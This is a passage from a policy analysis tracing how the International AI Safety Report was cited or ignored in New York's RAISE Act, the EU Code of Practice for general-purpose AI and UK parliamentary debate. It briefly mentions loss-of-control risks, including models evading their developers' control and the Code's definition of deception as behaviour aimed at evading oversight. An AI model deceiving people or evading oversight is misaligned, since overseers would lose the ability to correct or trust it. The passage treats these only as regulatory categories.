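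Committee staff explained the definition in terms of marginal risk. They wrote that a search engine might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide a user through making a new pathogen. The law's exclusions also reflect this idea. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already public in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". For information, the baseline therefore excludes other foundation models, so a developer can cite textbooks and websites to argue that its model adds nothing new, but not another company's chatbot.

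## New York's RAISE Act

California's legislators put some of the Report's content into law without naming the Report, and most of them got that content secondhand. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the Democrats who sponsored a similar bill in New York, quoted the Report by name in an opinion article and five press releases to show that experts took the dangers of frontier models seriously. They most often quoted a sentence from a passage about how uncertain the evidence is, but they left out the uncertainty.

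### The bill and its amendments

Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 5 March 2025, five weeks after the Report came out. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) describes it as inspired by SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before. The two bills set the same thresholds for computing power and training cost. The RAISE Act's original text required developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also forbade them to punish whistleblowers or to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

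The bill changed twice in early June, according to the legislation tracker Open States. By the time both houses passed it that month, it had lost the audits and the whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* quotes Bores's explanation that state labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. The version that passed, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

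Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. She had first got the Legislature to agree to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026.

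The amendment replaced the bill's text with one modelled largely on SB 53. It removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, redefined large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and placed enforcement of the new rules in its Department of Financial Services.

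The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by then through a portal the state has opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the developers' safety frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. From 2028, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report on safety incidents and recommend changes to the Act. Its staff could draw on later editions of the Report for this, but the Act does not require them to.

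### The sponsors' citations

The first known argument for the bill, the memo that accompanied it, does not use the Report in the passages that MultiState quotes. Bores called the bill's requirements "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect" and wrote that he was trying to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all".

Two months later, Bores and Gounardes cited the Report in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, an article for the political magazine *City & State*. They used it for a finding about biological weapons, that evaluators preferred one AI model's plans to those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time. The Report's executive summary is more cautious about such experiments. In it, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that a system "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet". They added that anyone trying to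 build such a weapon would still need substantial resources and expertise, and that much of the relevant research is classified. Bores and Gounardes mentioned neither point. They also wrote that developers, scientists and "international bodies" had all warned of "an imminent future" of AI-assisted attacks, although the experts behind the Report disagreed about whether the danger was near.

The phrase "international bodies" appeared again on 12 May in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), a press release responding to a Republican proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. The release links to a University of Oxford news item from May 2024, an article by Anthropic and the sponsors' own op-ed, but not to the Report.

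Gounardes's office first used the often-repeated sentence on 12 June, when the Senate passed the bill. In the background section of *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), the office wrote that the Report had "recently warned that near-future AI systems may result in" several harms, and linked to the full text.

The sponsors reused the sentence four times. On 31 July, in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), they responded to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had said that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". On 21 August, in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), they welcomed the decision by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to adhere to the EU's Code of Practice. *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) followed on 29 September, when Newsom signed SB 53, and *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) on 19 December, when Hochul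 signed their own bill. The quoted words stayed the same, but the text around them changed slightly.

| Date (2025) | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Senate passes the RAISE Act | The Report, "led by a panel of expert advisors", has "recently warned" |
| 31 July | Altman's remarks | "Has warned"; the panel is now "from 30 countries"; a second quotation, from "one recent report", appears |
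| 21 August | Companies adhere to the EU Code | No mention of the panel |
| 29 September | Newsom signs SB 53 | Still no panel; the "recent report" has now "noted" its point instead of having "warned" |
| 19 December | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | The panel from 30 countries returns; the Report moves ahead of the other quotation, now from "another recent report" that "warned" |

The description of the panel is wrong, because Bengio led the Report and the government-nominated advisers did not control its content. Together with the words "from 30 countries", the mistake makes the Report sound more like a statement by governments than it was.

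The second quotation is "the opportunity to establish effective AI governance frameworks may not remain open indefinitely". In the July and August releases, the words "recent report" link to the California working group's report. The sponsors did not name that report even in September, when they congratulated California on a law that grew out of it. A reader who did not follow the link could not know that the two quotations came from reports with several authors in common.

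The June release also quoted a newer and more specific finding from OpenAI, that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The later releases omitted this finding but kept the reference to the Report.

### One sentence from the Report to the news

The sentence comes from the key findings of the International AI Safety Report, which says that evidence of additional risks, beyond established harms, "is gradually emerging" as general-purpose AI becomes more capable. These risks include major effects on the labour market, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", and a loss of human control over the technology. The Report adds that experts interpret the evidence differently. Some think such risks "are decades away", while others think general-purpose AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

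Gounardes's office copied the list exactly, including the British spelling of "labour", but changed the text around it. The office replaced the experts' introductory remark about the state of the evidence with a prediction about what AI systems may do, and replaced their account of a disagreement about timing with "near-future". It also added that the listed risks were "among other potential risks to public safety", which suggests a longer list of similar dangers.

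On 25 November the sentence appeared in a TechRepublic article, *New York's RAISE Act* (2025), which said the Report had "warned of potential risks including 'AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks.'" This version dropped the labour market and loss of control too. The article also credited the Report to "over 100 experts from 30 countries", although the Report lists 96.

The journalist probably took the quotation from the sponsors. The article reproduces most of Gounardes's statement of 12 June and the "on the cusp" remark from the same release. The words it quotes from the Report are also part of the sponsors' longer quotation. But the June release doesn't mention the 30 countries or give the number of experts, so he must have used at least one other source, which could have been the Report itself.

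| Part of the passage | Report, January | Sponsors, June to December | TechRepublic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence still emerging | Yes | No | No |
| Labour market effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hacking and biological attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timing | Experts divided between decades and a few years | "Near-future" | None given |

TechRepublic's version of the quotation is the shortest. It is closer to the Report on timing than the press releases are, because it omits "near-future" and refers only to potential risks. However, the article uses the quotation to explain why regulation is urgent. The quotation comes just after a remark by Bores that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, and the writer introduces it with "Experts also echo this concern." Someone who read only the article would not learn that many of those experts might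 have thought the danger was decades away.

Another journalist confused the sponsors' language with the law. *‘A catastrophic risk to humanity’* (Waite, 2025), an article in the magazine *Dazed*, quoted the bill as stating that "Artificial intelligence is evolving faster than any technology in human history". That sentence is not in the text that the Legislature passed. It opens the background section of the June press release, directly before the claim of "catastrophic risks to humanity" and the citation of the Report.

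### Whether "has warned" is fair

The sponsors can reasonably defend the verb "warn", since people commonly warn of events they consider unlikely. The experts wrote twice in their introduction that "the stakes are high", and in the passage on the evidence dilemma they pointed out that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Bengio, in his chair's note, thought the progress shown by o3 "could have profound implications for AI risks". The sponsors also kept the words "may" and "potential", and readers don't expect a press release to reproduce every qualification in a report of nearly 300 pages.

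The case against calling the list a joint warning is that the experts qualified every item on it and reported disagreement among themselves. They wrote that many economists expect new jobs to offset job losses partly or even completely. They found it unclear whether AI would help attackers more than defenders in cyberspace, and they disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. The qualification appears in the sentence right after the list.

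On balance, "has warned" is a fair paraphrase, because the experts clearly presented these as dangers that policymakers should take seriously. "Near-future" is not, because timing was the one question on which the experts expressly disagreed, and the sponsors attributed the answer that favoured their case to the whole Report. The sponsors could have written that evidence of these risks was emerging and that some experts expected serious harm within a few years, which would have been accurate and about as long, and would still have given a reason to legislate.

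From July onwards, the surrounding paragraph made the problem worse. It opened by claiming a "growing consensus among experts" that the chance to address severe risks "may close soon". The California report made the considerably weaker claim that the opportunity may not last indefinitely. By placing the Report next to the claim of consensus, the sponsors implied that it reflected that consensus.

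The quotation also mentions the labour market, which the RAISE Act did not address. Bores had acknowledged in his memo that other problems with AI would need separate legislation. California's campaigners had cut the labour market from the same list of risks, which made the list match their bill. The New York sponsors quoted it more accurately, so part of their evidence did not support the bill they were proposing. The bill's definition of critical harm fitted biological attacks well, but it covered hacking only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention, a limit that SB 53 shares. The bill addressed loss of control mainly by requiring developers to test whether a model could evade control in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, and to report certain incidents of autonomous behaviour.

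Both Key Updates had been published by the time Hochul signed the bill, but the sponsors still quoted the January text. The Updates would have helped their case, especially the second, which reported that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently. This was recent evidence for the argument Gounardes had made since June, that companies should not be free to abandon their voluntary safety plans. The sponsors may not have known about the Updates, or they may have repeated a paragraph they had already used four times.

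This reuse suggests a symbolic use of the Report. The sponsors had their bill, and SB 1047 as a model for it, before their first known citation of the Report. None of the changes made in June 2025 or March 2026 has a known connection to the Report. The sponsors may well have believed what they quoted, and the Report may have strengthened their conviction, but the public record shows only that they found it useful for persuading others.

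### The Report's absence from the law and the governor's statement

The bill that passed in June did not mention the Report and had no findings section, where American legislators often set out their reasons. The 2026 amendment added findings. In the Assembly's version, the seventh expresses "concern that advanced artificial intelligence systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". The corresponding finding in SB 53 goes on to list risk categories and examples that resemble the Report's, but New York's leaves these out. Neither the seventh finding nor the next three, on disclosure, incident reporting and the duty of care, mention the Report.

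The amended New York law does cover loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, which the June bill's definition of critical harm had not listed separately. The wording matches SB 53, so California's statute is the obvious source, regardless of what the sponsors had quoted in the meantime.

Hochul did not name the Report when she signed the bill. Her statement, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, begins its description of AI almost exactly as the sponsors' June press release had, with AI "evolving faster than any technology in human history" and a list of benefits from new medicines to automating dull tasks. The sponsors then cited the Report, but Hochul's statement has only a general sentence that "experts and practitioners in the field readily acknowledge the potential for serious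 risks". Her staff evidently worked from the sponsors' language or a common source, and either removed the citation or never had it. Having just negotiated a weaker bill, she may have preferred the milder wording.

She took a similar line in September 2026, seven months after the second edition of the Report came out, and relied on warnings from AI developers. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* quotes her criticism of President Trump for failing to respond when the people building the most powerful systems were "sounding the alarm".

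### The opponents' arguments

The bill's opponents could also have used the Report. A lobbyist arguing that New York was acting too soon could have accurately quoted its remarks on distant risks and premature measures.

The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), dated 9 June, came close to this argument without mentioning the Report. The association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, objected to the burden of compliance, complaining that developers would have to foresee "every hypothetical downstream use" of their models and track "theoretical incidents". It did not discuss how likely the incidents were or cite any research on the question. It also argued that there were too few qualified auditors for the audits the bill then required, and that heavy duties would discourage companies from releasing open models, on which many start-ups depend.

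The free-market think tank Reason Foundation also did not mention the Report in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. The commentary objects that the bill never defined "unreasonable risk" and so left the Attorney General to decide what it meant. It cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who generally favours regulation but found some key definitions too broad or unclear. This was a serious criticism, and Hochul later made a similar one. But the commentary misstates the bill's threshold for critical harm as 100 million injured people instead of 100, and describes annual independent reviews that legislators had already removed.

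Other opponents concentrated on the economic and legal consequences:

- R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), a coalition letter from May, objected that developers would be liable when other people misused their models, even through applications that someone else had built.
- NetChoice's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) called the safe development of AI a "laudable" goal, but asked Hochul to reject the bill because differing state laws would burden a national industry.
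- The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open-source AI, called the claim that the bill was needed for safety "a red-herring" and warned that developers of open models could not assess every smaller model that others derived from theirs.
- Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, among others, told voters that state rules would help China win the AI race. According to TechRepublic, it campaigned specifically against Bores, who was running for Congress.

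The AI Alliance's objection is the closest to a dispute about the science, but it concerns whether the bill would reduce the risks, and the Report doesn't assess any bill. Timing partly explains the opponents' silence about the Report. The Consumer Technology Association wrote a month after the sponsors' op-ed but three days before they first published the sentence they went on to repeat. The Reason Foundation wrote later and quoted Bores's defence of the bill, so it had at least looked at the sponsors' case.

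Opponents of the bill also had a tactical reason to avoid the Report. If they had quoted the experts who expected no danger for decades, the sponsors would have been likely to quote the experts who disagreed, and the debate would have moved from the cost of compliance to the possibility of mass casualties. Industry groups had little to gain from that, particularly since several of their objections to the bill, such as the complaint that its definitions were vague, held whichever experts were right.

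## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and during its first months he was also finishing the International AI Safety Report. The Code and the Report cover many of the same dangers, but the Code's safety and security chapter never mentions the Report and probably takes its list of risks from older documents.

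### Legal role and drafting

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code supplies the detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the Code's overall aims as a better-functioning internal market and wider use of trustworthy AI.

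*GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch policy institute that took part in the drafting, describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and must demonstrate compliance another way. But Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

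The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. Nobody could therefore be fined for breaking them in 2025. According to the chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had nevertheless committed by 30 July to sign the code, while Meta refused.

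The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. According to the European Commission, there were around 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of member states. The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, both before the Report. Only the third draft, of 11 March 2025, and the final text could have drawn on the published Report. The earlier drafts could have drawn on the interim edition of May 2024, and Bengio knew the unpublished manuscript.

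### The Safety and Security chapter

The Code has three chapters, of which the safety and security chapter is the closest to the Report's subject. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text along with a statement by the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for it. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, as the EU defines it. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The chairs wrote the chapter expecting it to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

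A company that signs goes through the following steps:

1. It writes a framework that sets out "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of model capability, and the safeguards that each tier requires. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.
2. Before release, it identifies the risks of the model, tests the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
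3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds.
4. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already passed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. After release, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

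These commitments go further than California's SB 53, which does not require companies to use outside evaluators or to determine that risks are acceptable before release. Their main weakness is that each company sets its own risk tiers and standard of acceptable risk. The AI Office can question a bad justification, but the Code does not give it a common threshold for all companies.

### The Report's absence from the text

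The Code's Safety and Security chapter does not cite or name the International AI Safety Report anywhere in its recitals, ten commitments, glossary or four appendices. This is the chapter where a reader would most expect a citation, since the other two cover model documentation and copyright.

The Code does name two outside sources of expertise. A company's report to the AI Office must explain how far its security measures match international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report", a study of how to protect models from theft. When listing possible risks, a company must also take into account information from the AI Office, the AI Act's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or other initiatives that the AI Office endorses. The Code gives the example of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI.

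RAND's study sets out levels of protection that a company can aim for, which the International AI Safety Report deliberately leaves out. The March draft required signatories to meet at least the third of RAND's five security levels. The final version instead describes the attackers that companies must be able to resist, such as a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, and mentions RAND only as an example of guidance. The Network was useful because it could supply information from public authorities as new models came out. The Report reviews the science and makes no recommendations, so it had no obvious place in either provision.

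The AI Office could still endorse the Report as a source of information on risks, and companies may well find it in the literature reviews that the chapter suggests. But the EU has its own scientific panel to advise it on these models, so it has less need for an international one.

The chapter does not cite the International AI Safety Report, but it also cites no other review of the same science, and hardly anything besides EU law. The omission is not good evidence that the drafters had a low opinion of the report, which one of their own chairs had led.

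The March draft is a better test, because it appeared six weeks after the Report and refers to many more outside documents. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names cybersecurity and risk management standards and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. The chairs acknowledge the "evolving literature on AI governance" in their opening statement, and recommend up-to-date sources such as incident databases and risk registers. They do not mention the Report in either place, although it would have been relevant in both.

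The drafters also explained what they had changed since December, and why. They removed numerical performance indicators because companies could have gamed them, narrowed the forecasts they required because stakeholders said that capabilities are easier to predict than harm, and made the security rules more flexible after complaints that they were too prescriptive. They do not attribute any change to the Report in their explanations of the rules on risk assessment, safeguards and reporting, where instrumental use of it would most likely have appeared. If another part of a draft cited the Report, the drafters removed the citation before companies signed.

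### People who worked on both texts

The list of contributors gives a very different impression from the list of citations. At least five of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs had also worked on the Report:

| Person | Role in the Code | Role in the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical safeguards | Chair |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical safeguards | Lead writer |
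| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency | Writer |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance | Senior adviser |
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency and copyright | Member of the Expert Advisory Panel |

Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office, which organised the drafting, also sat on the Report's advisory panel.

The drafters therefore knew the Report's contents whether or not they cited it. For the same reason, it is difficult to tell what they took from it. The two projects overlapped in the autumn of 2024, and the Report's cut-off for new evidence, 5 December, fell between the first two drafts of the Code. An idea in both documents could have passed from either one to the other, or its author could have held it for years.

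The overlap is also uneven. Bengio and Privitera were two of the three leaders of the group on technical safeguards, but the group on risk assessment, led by Matthias Samwald, was responsible for identifying risks. All of them also had to write rules that fitted the AI Act and survived several rounds of comments from industry, civil society and governments, so Bengio could not simply transfer the Report's conclusions into the Code.

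### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The Report and the Code both use the term "systemic risk", but they define it differently. In the Report, systemic risks arise from the wide deployment of AI across society. In EU law, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics, which the Code repeats from the Act. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its effects can spread at scale through the many products and companies that rely on a model. The European Commission (2025) shortens this to "risks from the most advanced models".

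The Report and EU law define systemic risk differently. If thousands of firms replaced clerks with an ordinary chatbot that any of fifty companies could have supplied, the resulting unemployment would be a systemic risk in the Report's sense but not under EU law, because the harm does not depend on frontier capabilities. If a single new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, that would be a systemic risk under EU law even if only one person ever misused the model, but the Report would class it as malicious use.

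The meanings can overlap. If many hospitals and banks came to depend on one frontier model for work that no weaker model could do, a fault in it might count as systemic in both senses. The Code lists a model's reach, and the possibility that one failure sets off others, among the features that contribute to systemic risk, but a link to frontier capabilities is essential.

The AI Act and the International AI Safety Report use "systemic risk" differently, and neither meaning is based on the other. The European Parliament approved the Act, including its definition, in March 2024, two months before the Report's interim edition came out. The Report could have adopted the legal definition but used the term in its own way. Its chapter on systemic risks discusses jobs, market concentration and copyright, while the evidence relevant to the Code is in the chapters on malicious use and malfunctions.

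### The risk lists compared

Appendix 1.4 of the Code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess. They are systemic risks as the EU defines the term, but none of them falls into the category the Report calls systemic.

| Specified risk in the Code | Category in the Report | Difference in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Malicious use | The Report concentrates on biological and chemical attacks; the Code adds radiological and nuclear dangers, and accidents |
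| Loss of control | Malfunctions | The Code covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; in the Report's scenario there is also no clear way to regain control |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | The Code covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Malicious use | The Report discusses public opinion; the Code adds the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers |

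For the other risks in the Report, Appendix 1.1 directs companies to consider a longer list of examples, including discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The list does not name labour market effects, although "economic security" might cover some of them. A company must fully assess a risk from this list only if it finds that the risk has the three essential characteristics. It must always fully assess the four specified risks, and must also define capability tiers for each of them.

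The first draft of the Code listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. In December the drafters separated the main risks from "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that this made serious harms such as discrimination optional, contrary to the Act's definition. The final text keeps the division. It treats the automation of AI research as a possible source of risk, and mentions models that create or improve other models in its description of loss of control.

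The result resembles SB 53, although the Code adds manipulation. The Report found that the evidence of risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control was growing but disputed, and called the evidence on the effectiveness of AI-driven manipulation limited. The harms it called well established, such as bias, privacy violations and abusive imagery, are all on the Code's weaker list.

The EU's legal test covers risks specific to the most advanced models, so it tends to select new dangers, for which there has been little time to gather evidence. Biased answers and fake images are well documented because ordinary models have been producing them for years, but that also makes it hard to argue that they are specific to the most advanced models. People affected by these older harms have to rely on other EU laws, including those on data protection and discrimination. California's law also favours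 less documented risks, in its case because it requires a single, very large incident.

### Where the Code's list came from

The Code states in Appendix 1.4 that the four risks were chosen "taking into account international approaches", and refers to Article 56(1) and recital 110 of the AI Act. It does not name these approaches. A reader who knew of Bengio's involvement might assume the phrase refers to the Report.

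The phrase is older than the Report, however, and the drafters had explained it differently. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) gave standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations as examples, and the drafters repeated this in March 2025. The wording comes from the Act, which requires codes of practice to take account of international approaches.

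Recital 110 goes further and lists the dangers that such approaches had identified by the time the Act was written. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, especially the lowering of "barriers to entry" for people who want such weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them in operations. The recital also lists problems of control connected with "alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Code uses the same ideas, often in the same words, when it refers to lowered barriers to entry, automated vulnerability discovery, misalignment with human intent and self-replication. Much of the recital's list closely follows the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in October 2023 under its Hiroshima process, before even the interim edition of the Report existed.

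Harmful manipulation has a weaker basis in the recital, which refers to disinformation and threats to democratic processes. The Code's four risk categories correspond more closely, and almost exactly, to those in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, but the Code kept manipulation.

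Some labels match the Report. "Cyber offence" and "loss of control" are section titles in the Report, and the recital uses neither. The November draft of the Code used "loss of control", the second draft had "loss of oversight", and the third, published after the Report, had "loss of control" again. Since the phrase was in the Code before the Report came out, its return is weak evidence of the Report's influence. The interim edition also used both titles and may have influenced the drafters' vocabulary, but the phrases were common among AI researchers by then.

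A definition in the Code's glossary is more suggestive, and may be a small case of structural borrowing from the Report. The Code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour "to achieve goals that involve evading oversight". The Report describes deception and scheming in very similar terms in its section on loss of control. Researchers often define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs, so that part of the match is weak evidence of borrowing. The part about evading oversight is more distinctive, and Bengio and Privitera, who worked on both texts, could have carried it from one to the other.

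The list of risks is better explained by a common source. Recital 110 has the distinctive wording and the right date, the appendix refers to it explicitly, and it was part of the law that the drafters had to apply. At most, the drafters could have taken reassurance from the Report that the list was still scientifically respectable in 2025. That would be a conceptual or symbolic use, and it has left no record.

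### Acting on uncertain evidence

The Code leans towards early action on the evidence dilemma, which the Report left open. In the recitals, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where a lack of scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment", and agree to consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

The March draft traces the precautionary principle to a source independent of the Report, Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which deals with environmental policy. The drafters addressed the other half of the dilemma, the danger of burdening companies unnecessarily, through the principle of proportionality, which also comes from EU law and makes the depth of an assessment depend on the size of the risk.

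The practical rules are closer to the Report, because they combine the two measures that the Report had described as possible ways to ease the dilemma. A company must justify the release of any model to the AI Office, and if tests show that a model has reached a higher risk tier, the company must apply the safeguards for that tier. California's working group had proposed mainly disclosure.

But the drafters had arrived at this approach before the Report came out. In their December draft, they suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a company commits to safeguard Y if it finds capability X in a model. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies had already promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Report described arrangements that governments and companies were then developing, including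 the draft Code.

### The Code as evidence for the Report

In November 2025, the Report's second Key Update included the Code among the governance measures it described as too new to judge. This caution was appropriate because Bengio was assessing a text he had helped to write, and because the duties had applied for less than four months and the AI Office could not yet enforce them.

Later editions of the Report could draw more on the Code than on most laws, because it produces new information. Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks, test results, samples of model outputs and reports of serious incidents. In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs urged the AI Office to use these "unique insights" in international discussions.

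It is less certain how much of this information will reach the Report's writers. Companies need only publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk as EU law defines it. They may remove commercially sensitive details, and EU law requires the AI Office to keep confidential information secret. The Code lets one regulator learn more of what companies know, but independent scientists may see much less of the evidence.

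## Parliamentary hearings, inquiries and debates

Neither the British nor the Canadian parliament had a bill on frontier models to debate in late 2025. Their members questioned ministers, took evidence and held debates on many of the risks the Report covers, and occasionally someone cited it by name. The clearest citations come from a minister's covering letter, a witness who criticised the government, and a briefing by parliamentary librarians. MPs quoted Bengio's interviews and open letters more often than the Report he chaired.

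These cases came from general web searches and are examples rather than a complete count. The parliaments' own search tools might well turn up more. The comparison does not cover the Irish, Australian and European parliaments or the US Congress, whose members may also have cited the Report.

### The minister's letter to the science committee

On 29 January 2025, the day the Report came out, Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He also promised to place copies in the libraries of both Houses. The committee published his letter on 5 February (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Secretary of State*, 2025).

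Kyle began his letter with the "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth" that he and the Prime Minister had set out earlier that month. He then introduced the Report as the work of "100 world-leading AI experts" and pointed out that it made no policy recommendations. He mentioned only one of its findings, that people will enjoy the benefits of AI safely only if its risks are managed properly, and he did not name any of those risks.

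The letter also credits the Report with "significant progress made towards an international consensus" on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. That is a fair description of the process, which some 30 countries had backed, but a poor one of the findings on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, where the experts mainly reported that they disagreed. Kyle described the authorship more accurately than the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. He wrote that the panel of advisers from 30 countries had supported Bengio, while the sponsors wrote that the panel had led the Report.

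Kyle did not ask the committee to do anything with the Report, so his letter shows little more than that the Report was circulated. The letter did confirm that the UK, as host of the Bletchley summit, had "commissioned this report", though the government could still say that the findings were not its own.

### A complaint about current risks

A witness used that connection in evidence on the UK Parliament website, complaining that ministers had announced no plans for the "broad range of current AI risks" in "their own International AI Safety Report". The witness contrasted this with the government's AI opportunities plan, which had large ambitions for AI adoption, did little about its risks and did not mention human rights. The reference to human rights suggests that the evidence went to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The witness also mentioned a rumour that a government consultation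 had slipped "into the new year", which suggests that the evidence dates from late 2025.

The consultation was about a bill to introduce the binding rules that the Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The witness expected the bill to be too narrow. The government had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", so the witness thought it would do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

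"Their own" is only partly right, because the Report says it does not represent any government's views. The phrase was still an effective debating point because it presented ministers as ignoring advice they had paid for. The use is symbolic, since the witness evidently already wanted broader regulation and cited the Report to expose a gap. The witness's choice of material is unusual. California's legislators and the EU Code concentrated on severe risks for which the Report found the evidence disputed, whereas the witness wanted action on current risks, many of which the Report called well established, and used the Report's breadth to argue against a law covering only future models.

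The government's usual answer to this argument is that existing law already covers most uses of AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, gave that answer in a debate on 10 December 2025 (Hansard, 2025). He cited data protection and equality law on discrimination, competition law on price-fixing by algorithm, and the Online Safety Act on harmful content. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and specialist equality lawyer, interrupted to say that she knew of no British case on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described. Narayan replied that nobody had pointed out a gap in equality law to him, and offered to look at any she found. Russell did not cite the Report, but her objection supports the witness's complaint, because relying on a legal protection that nobody has managed to use may not be an adequate plan.

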